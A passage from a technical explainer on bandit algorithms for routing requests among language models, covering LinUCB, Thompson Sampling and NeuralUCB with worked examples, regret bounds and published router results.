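| 4 | other | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.02 | Large | 0.7 |
| 5 | maths | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.27 | Small | 0.8 |
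| 6 | other | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.03 | Large | 0.7 |
| 7 | maths | 0.65 | 1.26 | 0.54 | 1.30 | Large | 0.6 |

After round 1, the small model's matrix has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and its vector is (0.8, 0.8). Solving for the weights gives 0.27 for the constant and 0.27 for maths. LinUCB therefore predicts 0.53 for the small model on the next maths question. This is lower than the 0.8 the model just earned because the ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero. LinUCB also predicts 0.27 for the model on other requests, although the model hasn't answered any. One maths answer isn't enough to tell whether the credit belongs to the constant or to the maths feature, but the answer in round 3 begins to separate the two.

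By the end of round 6, the right model has the higher prediction for both kinds of request. The router still tries the large model on maths in round 7, because that model has answered only one maths question and the small one has answered two. As data accumulate, the small model's weights approach 0.4 and 0.4, and the large model's approach 0.7 and −0.1.

With α = 0.25, LinUCB would never call the large model. An untried model would score 0.35 on maths and 0.25 on other requests, and the small model's predictions are higher than both from its first answer onwards. UCB1 would eventually try the large model, because the bonus of a neglected arm grows with ln t. In LinUCB with a fixed α, a model's score on a given prompt changes only when that model is called, so nothing guarantees that a neglected model will eventually be tried.

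### Separate and shared weights

In the example, each model has its own weights, which Li and colleagues call a disjoint model. An operator can then add or remove a model without disturbing the others, but each model learns only from its own calls. Their hybrid model predicts

zᵀβ + xᵀθₐ,

where z describes the combination of request and arm, and all arms share the weights β. In routing, one entry of z might mark a coding prompt sent to a model specialised in code, so that results from one such model would inform the predictions for the next. Entries that describe only the prompt, such as its difficulty, add the same amount to every model's prediction. They can make the other weights easier to estimate but do not by themselves favour any model.

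Li and colleagues tested both versions on about 36 million page views for which Yahoo had picked the featured article at random. They described each visitor with six numbers: the visitor's degree of membership in each of five clusters, and a constant. The table below shows how many more clicks each method earned than a baseline that ignored these features. The baseline showed a random article on a fixed share of views and the most popular article on the rest. The last column gives the results when the algorithms learned from only 1% of the data.

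| Method | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| UCB without features | 0% | 9.7% |
| A separate UCB for each cluster | 11.6% | 13.3% |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| LinUCB, separate and shared weights | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Sharing weights helped when data were scarce and did slightly worse when they were plentiful. LinUCB with separate weights performed almost the same as running one UCB per cluster. Li and colleagues explain that about 85% of visitors belonged mostly to a single cluster, so the features were nearly cluster labels. LinUCB needs richer features than these to improve on running a separate UCB for each predefined segment.

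A routing pool usually has a few models that each answer thousands of requests, which favours separate weights for each model. Sharing weights is more attractive when the pool is large or a new model has just been added. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* extends LinUCB by placing prompts and models in one embedding space, where closeness indicates a good match. The method first learns this space from human preference data and then refines it with bandit feedback.

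### How large alpha would have to be

For the optimism argument to work, a model's score must be at least as high as its true expected reward, except with small probability. Li and colleagues gave the formula α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is 2.36 for an error probability δ of 5%. Their derivation treats the rewards as independent, given the prompts the model has answered. In a bandit problem they aren't independent, because whether LinUCB picks a model for the next maths question depends on how that model did on the last one.

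Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, pointed out this mistake and derived a width that allows for the dependence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie at all times inside the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂) ≤ w², with w = R√(2 ln(det(A)^½ / (δ det(λI)^½))) + √λ S.

R is a bound on the noise, and R = 0.5 is always large enough for rewards between 0 and 1. S is an upper bound on the length of the true weight vector. The ellipsoid is centred on the estimate θ̂ and is narrow in directions where the model has answered many prompts and long where it has answered few. The highest predicted reward for prompt x over all weights in the ellipsoid is xᵀθ̂ + w√(xᵀA⁻¹x), which is LinUCB's score with α = w.

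After n answers to prompts with feature vectors no longer than L, the determinant can't exceed (λ + nL²/d)ᵈ, so

w ≤ R√(d ln(1 + nL²/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ S.

For unit-length contexts, 10,000 observations, noise R = 0.5, λ = 1, S = 1 and 95% confidence:

- with 384 features, w = 0.5 × √(384 × 3.30 + 5.99) + 1 ≈ 18.8;
- with 26 features, w = 0.5 × √(26 × 5.95 + 5.99) + 1 ≈ 7.3.

An earlier width from 2008, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote for comparison, is about 1,560 for 384 features. The width depends on the number of features because the ellipsoid has to cover every possible prompt at once, including the one with the worst estimate.

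Routers use much smaller values of α. Bao and colleagues set it to 1 with 424 features, and Taberner-Miller sets it to 0.01 with 26. The table compares the resulting bonuses after a model has answered 10,000 prompts spread evenly over all directions.

| Features | Bonus at the theoretical width | Bonus at α = 1 | Bonus at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 3.6 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| 26 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

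A bonus of 3.6 is too large to be useful when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even with 10,000 answers from every model, the router would still choose mainly by how uncertain each model's predicted reward is. Real embeddings cluster in fewer directions, which reduces the determinant and therefore the width. But the width stays above 1 in this setting because the term √λ S alone equals 1.

Setting α to 1 or less removes the guarantee that every score is an upper bound, so the regret bounds for LinUCB no longer apply. The router can then drop a good model after an unlucky start, as UCB can when its bonus is too small, but it also makes far fewer calls to models that look worse. The section "Setting the confidence width and the prior" covers how operators tune this trade-off.

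### Regret and the number of features

If α equals the theoretical width, a call to the wrong model loses at most twice that model's bonus. The values of xᵀA⁻¹x over one model's n calls add up to at most 2d ln(1 + n/d), for unit-length contexts and λ = 1, whatever the order of the prompts. Together these facts limit the regret of K models over T requests to about

2w √(2KdT ln(1 + T/(Kd))).

Since w grows with √d, regret grows at most like d√(KT), apart from logarithms. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a regret bound of √(dT) for a variant of the algorithm, and also proves that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. In that paper d counts all the weights, so when each model has its own d weights, the bound becomes √(KdT), the rate that Sridhar and colleagues cite for linear routing.

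*Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies LinUCB to conversations in which a dissatisfied user tries again and the prompt may include the earlier answers. The router can't predict how the prompt will change, so the paper measures regret against the best model for the current prompt at each attempt. Its regret bound grows with √(KdTH), where H is the maximum number of attempts. The bound appears to omit the extra √d from the confidence width.

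For three models, 26 features and a million requests, the formula above gives a regret bound of about 720,000, when the most a router could lose is a million. Such bounds are therefore useful mainly for showing how regret scales. The average regret per request halves when traffic quadruples, and cutting the features from 384 to 26 lowers the √(KdT) rate by a factor of 3.8. The bound grows with √T, much faster than UCB1's logarithmic bound, because among many different prompts there may always be some on which two models are almost tied. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also proved a bound that grows roughly with the square of ln T, but it requires a minimum gap between the best and second-best choice in every round.

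### When rewards are not linear

All these results assume realizability, meaning that some set of weights reproduces each model's true expected reward exactly. This always holds in the two-feature example, because two weights can match any pair of averages, but it can fail with a third feature.

Suppose the features are a constant, "maths" and "long". One model gets a reward of 0.8 on every kind of prompt except long maths questions, where it gets 0.2. A second model gets 0.7 on everything. If all four kinds of prompt are equally common, the best linear fit for the first model predicts 0.95 for short non-maths prompts, 0.65 for short maths questions, 0.65 for long non-maths prompts and 0.35 for long maths questions. The router therefore sends all the short maths questions and long non-maths prompts to the second model and loses 0.1 each time. These prompts are half the traffic, so the total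 loss is 50,000 per million requests. More data does not correct this, because once the first model receives only short non-maths prompts, the regression fits those more and more closely, and its predictions for the two misjudged kinds fall further, to about 0.6.

Theorists measure the problem by ε, the largest difference between the true expected reward and the closest linear function. Here ε is 0.15. According to the review in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), the best known regret bounds gain a term of ε√d · T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 26 features and an ε of only 0.02, this term adds about 0.1 per request to the bound, more than most of the gaps a router has to detect. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) finds that LinUCB's extra term grows slightly faster than T with an ordinary ridge penalty,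 but linearly in T with a larger penalty proportional to Tε².

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with optimal regret on linear problems has regret proportional to T on some nonlinear problem. Changing the expected reward of a single arm in a linear problem is enough to create one.

These are worst cases, and a poor linear fit does harm only when it changes which model ranks first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a "robust region" of problems in which LinUCB keeps its usual regret of d√T even when the linear predictions are far off. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* reaches a similar result when the error at each choice is small relative to how much worse that choice is than the best one. In routing, errors therefore do less damage on prompts where one model is far ahead than on prompts where the top models are close.

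An operator who doesn't know whether LinUCB or plain UCB will work better can also use both. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) runs them under a higher-level bandit algorithm that chooses between them. The combination benefits from LinUCB if rewards are linear and can fall back on UCB if the context turns out to be useless. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of choosing the right method from the start. The section "Does a linear reward model suffice?" covers tests on real prompts.

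### Routers built on LinUCB

*MetaLLM* (Nguyen, Dao et al., 2024) applies LinUCB to language models with few changes. The features are an embedding of the prompt from the text encoder Sentence-BERT, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus p times the model's cost. MetaLLM first runs every model on a training set and fits one ridge regression to each model's results. It then continues with the usual LinUCB scores and updates.

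They tested this on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with four models that OpenAI retired in January 2024. The strongest, text-davinci-002, classified 91.5% correctly at $4.80 per 10,000 reviews. MetaLLM reached 92.6% at $2.05, less than half the cost, but the gain in accuracy is only nine reviews out of 872. On the MMLU exam, with four newer models, MetaLLM scored 80.9% against 80.2% for the best single model, Qwen, at 11% lower cost. They also tried charging each query its actual cost instead of a fixed price per model. This brought no significant improvement and could lower accuracy at high budgets. They suspect that charging the actual cost pushed long, difficult queries towards cheap models.

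Prior training made much of the difference. Without it, MetaLLM reached at most 88.3% on the reviews, and on MMLU it sent every question to Gemma, the cheapest and weakest of the four models, and scored 64.3%. The cause is probably the problem shown in the worked example. If α is small, a model that goes first and answers most questions correctly soon outscores every untried model, and the untried models' scores never rise.

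Bao and colleagues also had weak results from a cold start. Their router chose among ten models over 5,000 prompts, so LinUCB had to estimate 424 weights per model from an average of about 500 prompts each. The router scored 69.8, slightly below always calling DeepSeek-chat. A version that began with weights fitted to every model's answers scored 72.1. Rewording a prompt changed the chosen model 16.7% of the time, because the top scores were often nearly equal. Choosing the model with the better overall average when the top two were within 0.02 of each other cut this to 2.4%, but lowered the score by 0.86 points.

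Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MixLLM*, kept LinUCB's uncertainty matrix but replaced its linear predictions. Their system has four main parts:

- A text encoder, which they fine-tuned so that prompts from the same subject area lie close together. To define the areas, a tagging model labelled the training prompts, and the researchers sorted its more than 6,000 tags into 20 domains.
- A random forest for each model, which averages many decision trees to predict answer quality.
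- A second predictor for each model, which estimates the length of the answer and so its cost.
- A score that combines predicted quality and cost, adds α xᵀA⁻¹x with α = 0.01, and subtracts a penalty for models with long waiting times.

The bonus has no square root, so it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of similar prompts rather than to the square root of that number. After 99 identical unit-length prompts, with λ = 1, it is 0.0001, compared with 0.001 under LinUCB's formula. The bonus also measures the uncertainty of a linear regression, but the system predicts with a random forest, which may be wrong even where the bonus is small. The theory behind LinUCB's confidence ellipsoid therefore doesn't apply.

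On RouterBench, with a limit of 30 seconds per answer, MixLLM reached 97.25% of GPT-4's quality at 24.18% of its cost. The best competing router reached 96.39% at 32.94%. The fine-tuned encoder helped most at the lowest budgets, where it raised quality from 53.1% to 56.2%. At the highest budgets, it raised quality from 75.8% to 76.4%.

Wang and colleagues also compared learning from full feedback before launch with learning online from bandit feedback after launch. MixLLM's quality was 69.7% after training on 30% of the data in advance, and learning online from the other 70% raised it to 71.3%. Training on 80% in advance gave 75.5% without any online learning. Online learning helped more when the test prompts came from domains missing from the earlier data, raising quality from 71.4% to 73.9%, compared with 75.5% to 76.5% on familiar domains.

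## Thompson Sampling: choosing by a draw from current beliefs

Thompson Sampling, which William Thompson described in 1933, uses random draws to choose a model. For each model, the router keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the model's reward given the answers seen so far. For every request, it draws one reward per model from these distributions and calls the model with the highest draw. Two identical requests that arrive before the next update can therefore go to different models, whereas UCB and LinUCB would send both to the model with the highest score.

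This procedure calls each model with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the data and the prior. A model that is almost certainly not the best therefore gets few requests, and exploration fades as the posteriors narrow. Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, argued for the method when few researchers used it. They add that it is easy to implement and, in its simplest form, has no parameter to tune.

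### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose each answer either passes or fails, for example because a test suite checks it. The unknown quantity for each model is its pass rate θ, and a Beta distribution describes beliefs about it. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every pass rate as equally likely. Each pass multiplies the density by θ and each failure by 1 − θ, so after S passes and F failures the posterior is Beta(S + 1, F + 1). Each request takes three steps:

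1. For every model, draw a pass rate from Beta(Sₐ + 1, Fₐ + 1).
2. Call the model with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that model's S if the answer passes, or to its F if it fails.

Suppose model A has passed on 8 of 10 requests and model B on 3 of 4. After these 14 requests, UCB1 scores A at 0.8 + √(2 ln 14 / 10) = 1.53 and B at 0.75 + √(2 ln 14 / 4) = 1.90, so it calls B with probability 1.

Under Thompson Sampling, A's posterior is Beta(9, 3) and B's is Beta(4, 2). The density of Beta(4, 2) is 20θ³(1 − θ), so B's draw exceeds a given value x with probability 1 − 5x⁴ + 4x⁵. The remaining step is to average this over A's draws. For Beta(9, 3), the mean of x⁴ is 33/91 and the mean of x⁵ is 33/112, so

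P(B's draw is higher) = 1 − 5 · 33/91 + 4 · 33/112 = 19/52 ≈ 0.37.

Thompson Sampling therefore calls B about 37% of the time. The table keeps the same pass rates and adds data.

| Record of A | Record of B | UCB1 score of A | UCB1 score of B | Chance that Thompson Sampling calls B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 4 | 1.53 | 1.90 | 37% |
| 80 of 100 | 30 of 40 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 300 of 400 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 2% |

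In the last row, UCB1 still calls B, although the data make it about 98% likely that A is better. UCB1 would not have produced such a lopsided record itself, because it would have called B more often. Much of the contrast comes from UCB1's wide bonus. KL-UCB, whose narrower bonus suits pass/fail rewards, would call A in that row, with a score of about 0.85 for A against 0.83 for B.

Chapelle and Li ran simulations with 10 and 100 arms. The best arm succeeded half the time, and the others were 2 or 10 percentage points worse. They compared Thompson Sampling with a version of UCB that has a tighter bonus than UCB1. Thompson Sampling had lower regret, which grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate. They updated both algorithms only after every 100 choices, which probably helped Thompson Sampling.

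The open-source vLLM Semantic Router offers this method for choosing among language models. It learns from users' ratings, and the operator can set the starting values of a and b. It can also keep separate distributions for each user, which lets it learn individual preferences but leaves much less data for each distribution.

When a judge gives a score r between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail, the router can convert it by tossing a coin that lands on "pass" with probability r. This preserves each model's mean score but adds noise. At Mistral's mean of 0.923, the tosses have a standard deviation of 0.27. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, as in the earlier example, the router needs three to four times as many answers to estimate the mean as precisely as it could from the raw scores.

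### Linear rewards

LinTS, the linear version, uses the same statistics as LinUCB: a matrix Aₐ and estimated weights θ̂ₐ for each model. For every request, it draws weights θ̃ₐ from N(θ̂ₐ, v²Aₐ⁻¹), a Gaussian distribution centred on the estimate, and calls the model with the highest xᵀθ̃ₐ. The setting v controls the spread of the draws. If each model has its own weights, the drawn reward is

xᵀθ̃ₐ = xᵀθ̂ₐ + v zₐ √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x),

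where zₐ is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution. This is LinUCB's score with α replaced by v zₐ, which is negative half the time. A router with separate weights can therefore draw one number per model instead of a whole weight vector.

In round 7 of the earlier two-feature example, LinUCB called the large model on a maths question, although it predicted 0.54 for the large model and 0.65 for the small one. With v = 1, the difference between the two models' draws has a standard deviation of 0.97, so LinTS would call the large model 46% of the time.

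The two methods differ more when the exploration setting is small. LinUCB never tried the large model with α = 0.25, but LinTS eventually would with v = 0.25. Even once the small model's predictions have settled at 0.8 on maths and 0.4 on other requests, the untried large model has a 1.2% chance of being chosen for each maths question and a 5.5% chance for each other request. But at v = 0.1, the chance for each other request falls to about 1 in 30,000, so a very small v can keep a good model from being tried almost as completely as a small α.

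Thompson Sampling assumes a likelihood, which describes how rewards vary around their mean, and a prior, which specifies which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. LinTS uses a Gaussian for both. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) uses these Gaussians only to design the algorithm. Its regret bound holds for any noise of limited size, whether or not the prior is right, but like LinUCB's bound, it requires realizability. The section "Setting the confidence width and the prior" covers how a wrong prior hurts performance.

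### Why theory widens the draws

How much LinTS has to explore depends on which kind of regret a guarantee covers. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, distinguish Bayesian regret from worst-case regret. Bayesian regret treats the true weights as a random draw from the prior and averages over them. Worst-case regret treats the true weights as fixed, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of weights. An operator has only one pool of models and usually chooses the prior for convenience, so a bound on Bayesian regret is a weaker assurance than a bound on worst-case regret.

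LinTS has a Bayesian regret bound that grows with d√T, apart from logarithms, which is the best possible rate in general. The worst-case bound that Agrawal and Goyal proved grows with d^(3/2)√T, an extra factor of √d. They also had to widen the draws by setting

v = R√(9d ln(t/δ)),

where R limits the noise, t is the number of requests and δ the allowed probability of failure. With R = 0.5, t = 10,000 and δ = 5%, v is 27 for 26 weights and 103 for 384 weights. LinUCB's theoretical widths for the same cases were 7.3 and 18.8. After a model has answered 10,000 prompts spread evenly over 26 directions, its draws would still have a standard deviation of 1.4. With rewards between 0 and 1, the router would be choosing almost at random.

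Agrawal and Goyal proved a second bound that matters more for routing. It grows with d√(T log N), where N is the number of arms, and their guarantee is the smaller of the two bounds. With three models, log N is about 1, so the extra √d disappears from the regret rate, although the algorithm still uses the same wide draws.

Hamidi and Bayati showed that the widening is necessary in general. Let E = θ − θ̂ be the error in the estimated weights and C = θ̃ − θ̂ the random displacement of a draw. If the estimate for the best choice is too low, LinTS will rate that choice highly enough only when C makes up for E along the choice's feature vector. E and C can have the same typical length, but when the feature vector points along E, the full length of E lowers the estimate, while a random C has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction.

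In their example, LinTS picks between this choice and an alternative known to have zero reward. Calling the alternative provides no information, so the estimate stays wrong and LinTS repeats the mistake. In their sketch, the better choice has a true reward of √d/2 but an estimated reward of −√d/2, and the draws have a standard deviation of about 1.1. LinTS picks the better choice only when its draw is positive, and the chance of that on each request is about 1% for d = 26 and about 1 in 10¹⁸ for d = 384.

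That sketch relies on an adversary who knows the estimation error and picks the options accordingly. In Hamidi and Bayati's formal examples, the options can instead be fixed in advance, and LinTS fails because it assumes the wrong variance for the prior or the noise. It can fail even when the rewards are less noisy than it assumes. In these examples, regret grows in proportion to T for a number of rounds that is exponential in d.

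Real routing is easier in at least one respect, because calling any model usually reveals something about it. Hamidi and Bayati also proved that if the feature vectors of the best choices are diverse enough, a slightly modified LinTS needs much less widening, and the amount doesn't grow with d except through logarithmic factors. Varied traffic is more likely to meet that condition than a long run of similar prompts.

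Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, gave the wider draws a Bayesian interpretation. They raised the likelihood of every reward to a power between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts as only a fraction of one. For Gaussian rewards, a power of 1/d multiplies the noise variance by d, which widens the draws by a factor of √d. Their general regret bound grows exponentially with d, but a power proportional to 1/d reduces it to d^(3/2)√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved a lower bound of d^(3/2)√T for that power, so the extra √d comes from the widening itself and not from a loose proof. Their setting allows infinitely many actions, so this lower bound does not directly cover a router with a handful of models.

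Another reason to widen the draws is to make valid statistical inference possible from the data that the algorithm collects. A model with a run of bad answers stops receiving calls, so its recorded average tends to stay too low and ordinary confidence intervals can be misleading. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) and *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) address this by inflating the variance. In the second paper's bound for Thompson Sampling without context, the number of calls to an inferior arm grows roughly in proportion to the inflation. An operator who wants to use routing logs to compare providers may accept these extra calls.

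### Why practice narrows them

Chapelle and Li found that drawing from a narrower posterior often lowered regret over the periods they tested. In a simulation with ten arms and a gap of 0.02, they doubled both parameters of the Beta posterior, which keeps its mean and roughly halves its variance. Results varied more with the narrower posterior, and regret was very large in some of the 1,000 runs. Over a long enough period, the unmodified posterior also had lower average regret.

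Their second test used real advertisements and page visits but simulated the clicks. The router predicted clicks by logistic regression, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, and approximated the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Regret was 3.81% with the standard draws. Halving their standard deviation lowered regret slightly, to 3.72%, but reducing it to a quarter raised regret to 4.45%. LinUCB's best result was 4.14%, and always choosing the advertisement with the highest predicted click rate gave 5.00%.

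The approximate posterior worked well here, with 95% intervals that contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time. However, the researchers generated the clicks from a logistic model of the same form as the one they fitted, and real users' reactions to a language model's answers may not follow such a formula.

These results are compatible with the theory, because wide draws protect against rare failures like those Hamidi and Bayati constructed. The width of UCB's bonus involves the same trade-off. An operator with one live router gets only one run, so an average over simulations can understate the risk.

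### Delayed and batched feedback

A router often has to make many choices before it gets feedback on any of them. Users rate answers late or in bulk, a judge may score a day's logs overnight, and a busy service sends many requests while earlier ones are still running.

Suppose 100 requests arrive before the next reward, and the records are still 8 of 10 for A and 3 of 4 for B. UCB1 sends all 100 to B. Thompson Sampling sends about 37 to B and 63 to A, so the worse model gets only part of the batch, and the next update includes data on both models. *Smooth Sequential Optimisation with Delayed Feedback* (2021) describes Thompson Sampling as well suited to batched updates because its choices are random.

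Chapelle and Li's simulation is early evidence for this advantage. The algorithms chose among ten items to recommend, each with its own success rate, and a new item replaced one of the ten every 1,000 steps on average. Feedback arrived only at fixed intervals. The table shows regret after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs.

| Steps between updates | UCB | Thompson Sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
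| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

Without delay, UCB's regret was already 2.65 times Thompson Sampling's, so delay explains only the rise from 2.65 to 3.82. Update intervals of up to 32 steps did little harm to either method, but an interval of 1,000 steps multiplied UCB's regret by 9.4 and Thompson Sampling's by 6.5. At that interval, a new item appears about once per batch. UCB gives an untried item a very high score, so most new items probably received every request until the next update.

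They also replayed 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page for which the site had chosen articles at random. UCB performed well with updates every 10 minutes, but its click rate fell significantly as the delay grew. With updates every hour, Thompson Sampling was significantly better than the other methods.

An operator can reduce UCB's disadvantage by counting each call when it is sent, not when its reward returns. In the example above, if B's average stays at 0.75, five pending calls to B lower its score enough for A to get the next request. The same correction works for LinUCB because the matrix Aₐ depends only on the prompts. Chapelle and Li's experiments do not include UCB with this correction, so they may overstate how much a router needs random draws.

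### Learning from comparisons

Users often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score either one. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a router that learns from such preferences. The router uses Feel-Good Thompson Sampling, which Tong Zhang proposed in 2022 because ordinary LinTS has higher worst-case regret than necessary.

Feel-Good Thompson Sampling gives extra probability to weights that predict a high reward for the best available choice, instead of widening the posterior in all directions. This makes optimistic draws more frequent, and Zhang's regret bounds match the lower bound for linear bandits. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) extended the method to pairwise comparisons, with a regret bound that grows as d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chiang and colleagues applied that version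 to language models.

All models share one set of weights θ, and a feature vector φₐ describes the current prompt combined with model a. Each request takes four steps:

1. Draw two sets of weights, each from its own posterior.
2. For each set, find the model with the highest predicted utility, θᵀφₐ. These are the two models to compare.
3. Call both models and ask the user which answer is better.
4. Add the prompt, the two models and the preference to the history, which changes both posteriors.

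If both draws select the same model, which should happen more often as the router learns, the comparison adds no information about preferences. Regret on each request is the best model's utility minus the average utility of the two chosen models.

The method assumes that users prefer the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂))), where u₁ and u₂ are the two models' utilities. Each past comparison then multiplies the posterior by exp(−L), with

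L = η ln(1 + exp(−y θᵀ(φ₁ − φ₂))) − μ maxₐ θᵀ(φₐ − φ_other).

Here y is 1 if the user preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. The first term favours weights that agree with the user's preference. In the second, "feel-good" term, φ_other belongs to the model that the other draw selected. This term favours weights under which some available model would beat that model. The settings η and μ control the strength of the two terms. This posterior has no simple formula, so Chiang and colleagues sample from it approximately, using a gradient method that adds random noise at every step.

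How well the router learned depended heavily on the features. One simulation used five MMLU subjects and an imaginary expert for each. With features from a general-purpose OpenAI text encoder, regret rose almost in a straight line, meaning that the router learned very little. The researchers then fine-tuned small open encoders to place prompts from the same category close together. They described each model by an average of the categories, weighted toward those where it did well.

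On RouterBench's eleven models, the router had lower regret with the best of these features than with the OpenAI encoder. It did best when each model's description included only the categories in which that model ranked among the top three. The fine-tuned features also helped when questions from ARC, a science exam absent from the earlier data, appeared partway through the test. MixInstruct is a collection of instructions with answers from eleven open models, and ChatGPT had compared every pair of answers. No model ranked first on more than about 21% of the examples, and the router again had lower regret with the fine-tuned features.

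These experiments compare ways of describing prompts and models. They do not compare Feel-Good Thompson Sampling with LinUCB or ordinary LinTS, so they provide no evidence that the algorithm itself is better. Chiang and colleagues emphasise that the router needs only 35 prompts for preparation, but in the RouterBench test it also received considerable help from the model descriptions. These contain each model's average score and cost on every benchmark, taken from RouterBench's full table of stored answers, and the preferences were simulated from the same average scores.

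Comparisons can also carry little information. On MMLU, GPT-4 leads the open model Yi-34B by 0.085. If utility is simply the score, GPT-4 wins only 52% of comparisons under the preference formula. By Hoeffding's inequality, identifying the better model with a 5% chance of error would take about 3,300 comparisons, or 6,600 answers. With a separate score for each answer, 415 answers from each model would be enough. Real users may detect the difference more reliably than the formula implies, but the operator still pays for two answers whenever the draws select different models.

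### Sampling response times at Ramp

Thompson Sampling can also learn how quickly a model responds, which requires no judge or user rating. The financial technology company Ramp says in *What is an LLM router?* that its router uses "a Thompson-sampling approach" and shifts traffic towards the models that do best on real requests. Ramp gives few details there, but a case study by the software company ZenML, *Cost-Efficient LLM Routing with Online Learning and Thompson Sampling*, gives a fuller description.

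According to ZenML, Ramp's system samples response times but not failure rates. It estimates each candidate's failure rate with a moving average that gives recent calls more weight. For response times, it assumes that their logarithm follows a normal distribution, and it keeps a posterior over that distribution's mean and variance. For each request, the router draws a mean and a variance for every candidate and calculates the probability of missing the caller's deadline. The estimated risk of a bad outcome is

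P(failure) + (1 − P(failure)) · P(too late, given no failure).

The router combines this risk with each candidate's price, ranks the candidates and tries them in order. It accounts for answer quality only through each caller's list of acceptable models, so the random draws do not explore quality.

A candidate can be a different model or a different service tier of the same model. Some providers sell a cheaper "flex" tier with less predictable response times, and Ramp says in *Introducing Router.com* that its router uses that tier when it is as fast as the standard one. In one deployment with a six-second deadline, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite began to reject requests because of rate limits, so the router moved traffic to the flex tier of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Nano until Gemini recovered. The two GPT tiers had median response times of 1.73 and 1.84 seconds and 95th-percentile times of 6.22 and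 6.34 seconds. Log-normal curves fitted to these figures put 5.5% and 5.8% of responses past the deadline. Because these risks were so similar, the router chose the flex tier, which cost half as much as the standard one.

ZenML reports cost savings of more than 25% and a 0.09 percentage point fall in the error rate across a broader experiment. The case study does not give the baseline for the savings or test whether the fall in errors was larger than chance. It also does not compare Thompson Sampling with a simpler rule based on average response times, so the savings may come mostly from having cheaper tiers to choose from.

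## Neural bandits: learning a non-linear reward

LinUCB and LinTS add up the separate effects of a prompt's features, so they miss effects that appear only when features combine. In the earlier example, one model earned 0.8 on every kind of prompt except long maths questions, where it earned 0.2. A linear model cannot match those rewards, but this formula does:

0.8 − 0.6 · max(0, maths + long − 1).

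The max term is 1 for a long maths question and 0 for everything else. A neural network adds up many terms of this form, called hidden units, and learns the numbers inside them from data. Neural bandits use such a network to predict rewards.

An operator could also fix LinUCB by adding a feature for prompts that are both long and about maths. But the operator would have to know which combination matters, and an embedding of 384 numbers has 73,536 possible pairs. However, the text encoder is itself a large neural network, so its embedding may already have a direction that separates long maths questions from the rest. The section "Does a linear reward model suffice?" covers tests of this.

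### NeuralUCB

*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) introduced NeuralUCB. Like LinUCB, it scores each arm by adding an exploration bonus to the predicted reward, but it computes both from a neural network.

One network serves every model in the pool. To tell the models apart, the router gives each one its own block in a longer input vector. It puts the prompt's features in the block of the model it is scoring and fills the other blocks with zeros, so three models and 26 features make 78 inputs. The network has m hidden units per layer and p adjustable parameters, which together form θ. The router also keeps a p × p matrix Z, which starts as λ times the identity. Each request takes five steps:

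1. For every model a, compute the predicted reward f(xₐ; θ) and its gradient gₐ. The gradient is a list of p numbers, which give the rate at which the prediction changes with each parameter.
2. Give every model the score Uₐ = f(xₐ; θ) + γ√(gₐᵀZ⁻¹gₐ / m).
3. Call the model with the highest score and observe its reward r.
4. For that model only, add gₐgₐᵀ/m to Z.
5. Retrain the network on all past prompts and rewards.

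Retraining looks for the parameters that minimise

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − rᵢ)² + ½ mλ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ holds the random values with which the network began. The second term is a ridge penalty that pulls the parameters towards θ₀ instead of zero, and every retraining starts again from θ₀.

The gradient can replace the feature vector because a small change in the parameters changes the prediction by roughly the gradient times that change. The bonus is therefore large when a prediction depends on parameters that past answers leave uncertain. Without hidden units, the prediction is xᵀθ and its gradient is x, so NeuralUCB reduces to LinUCB.

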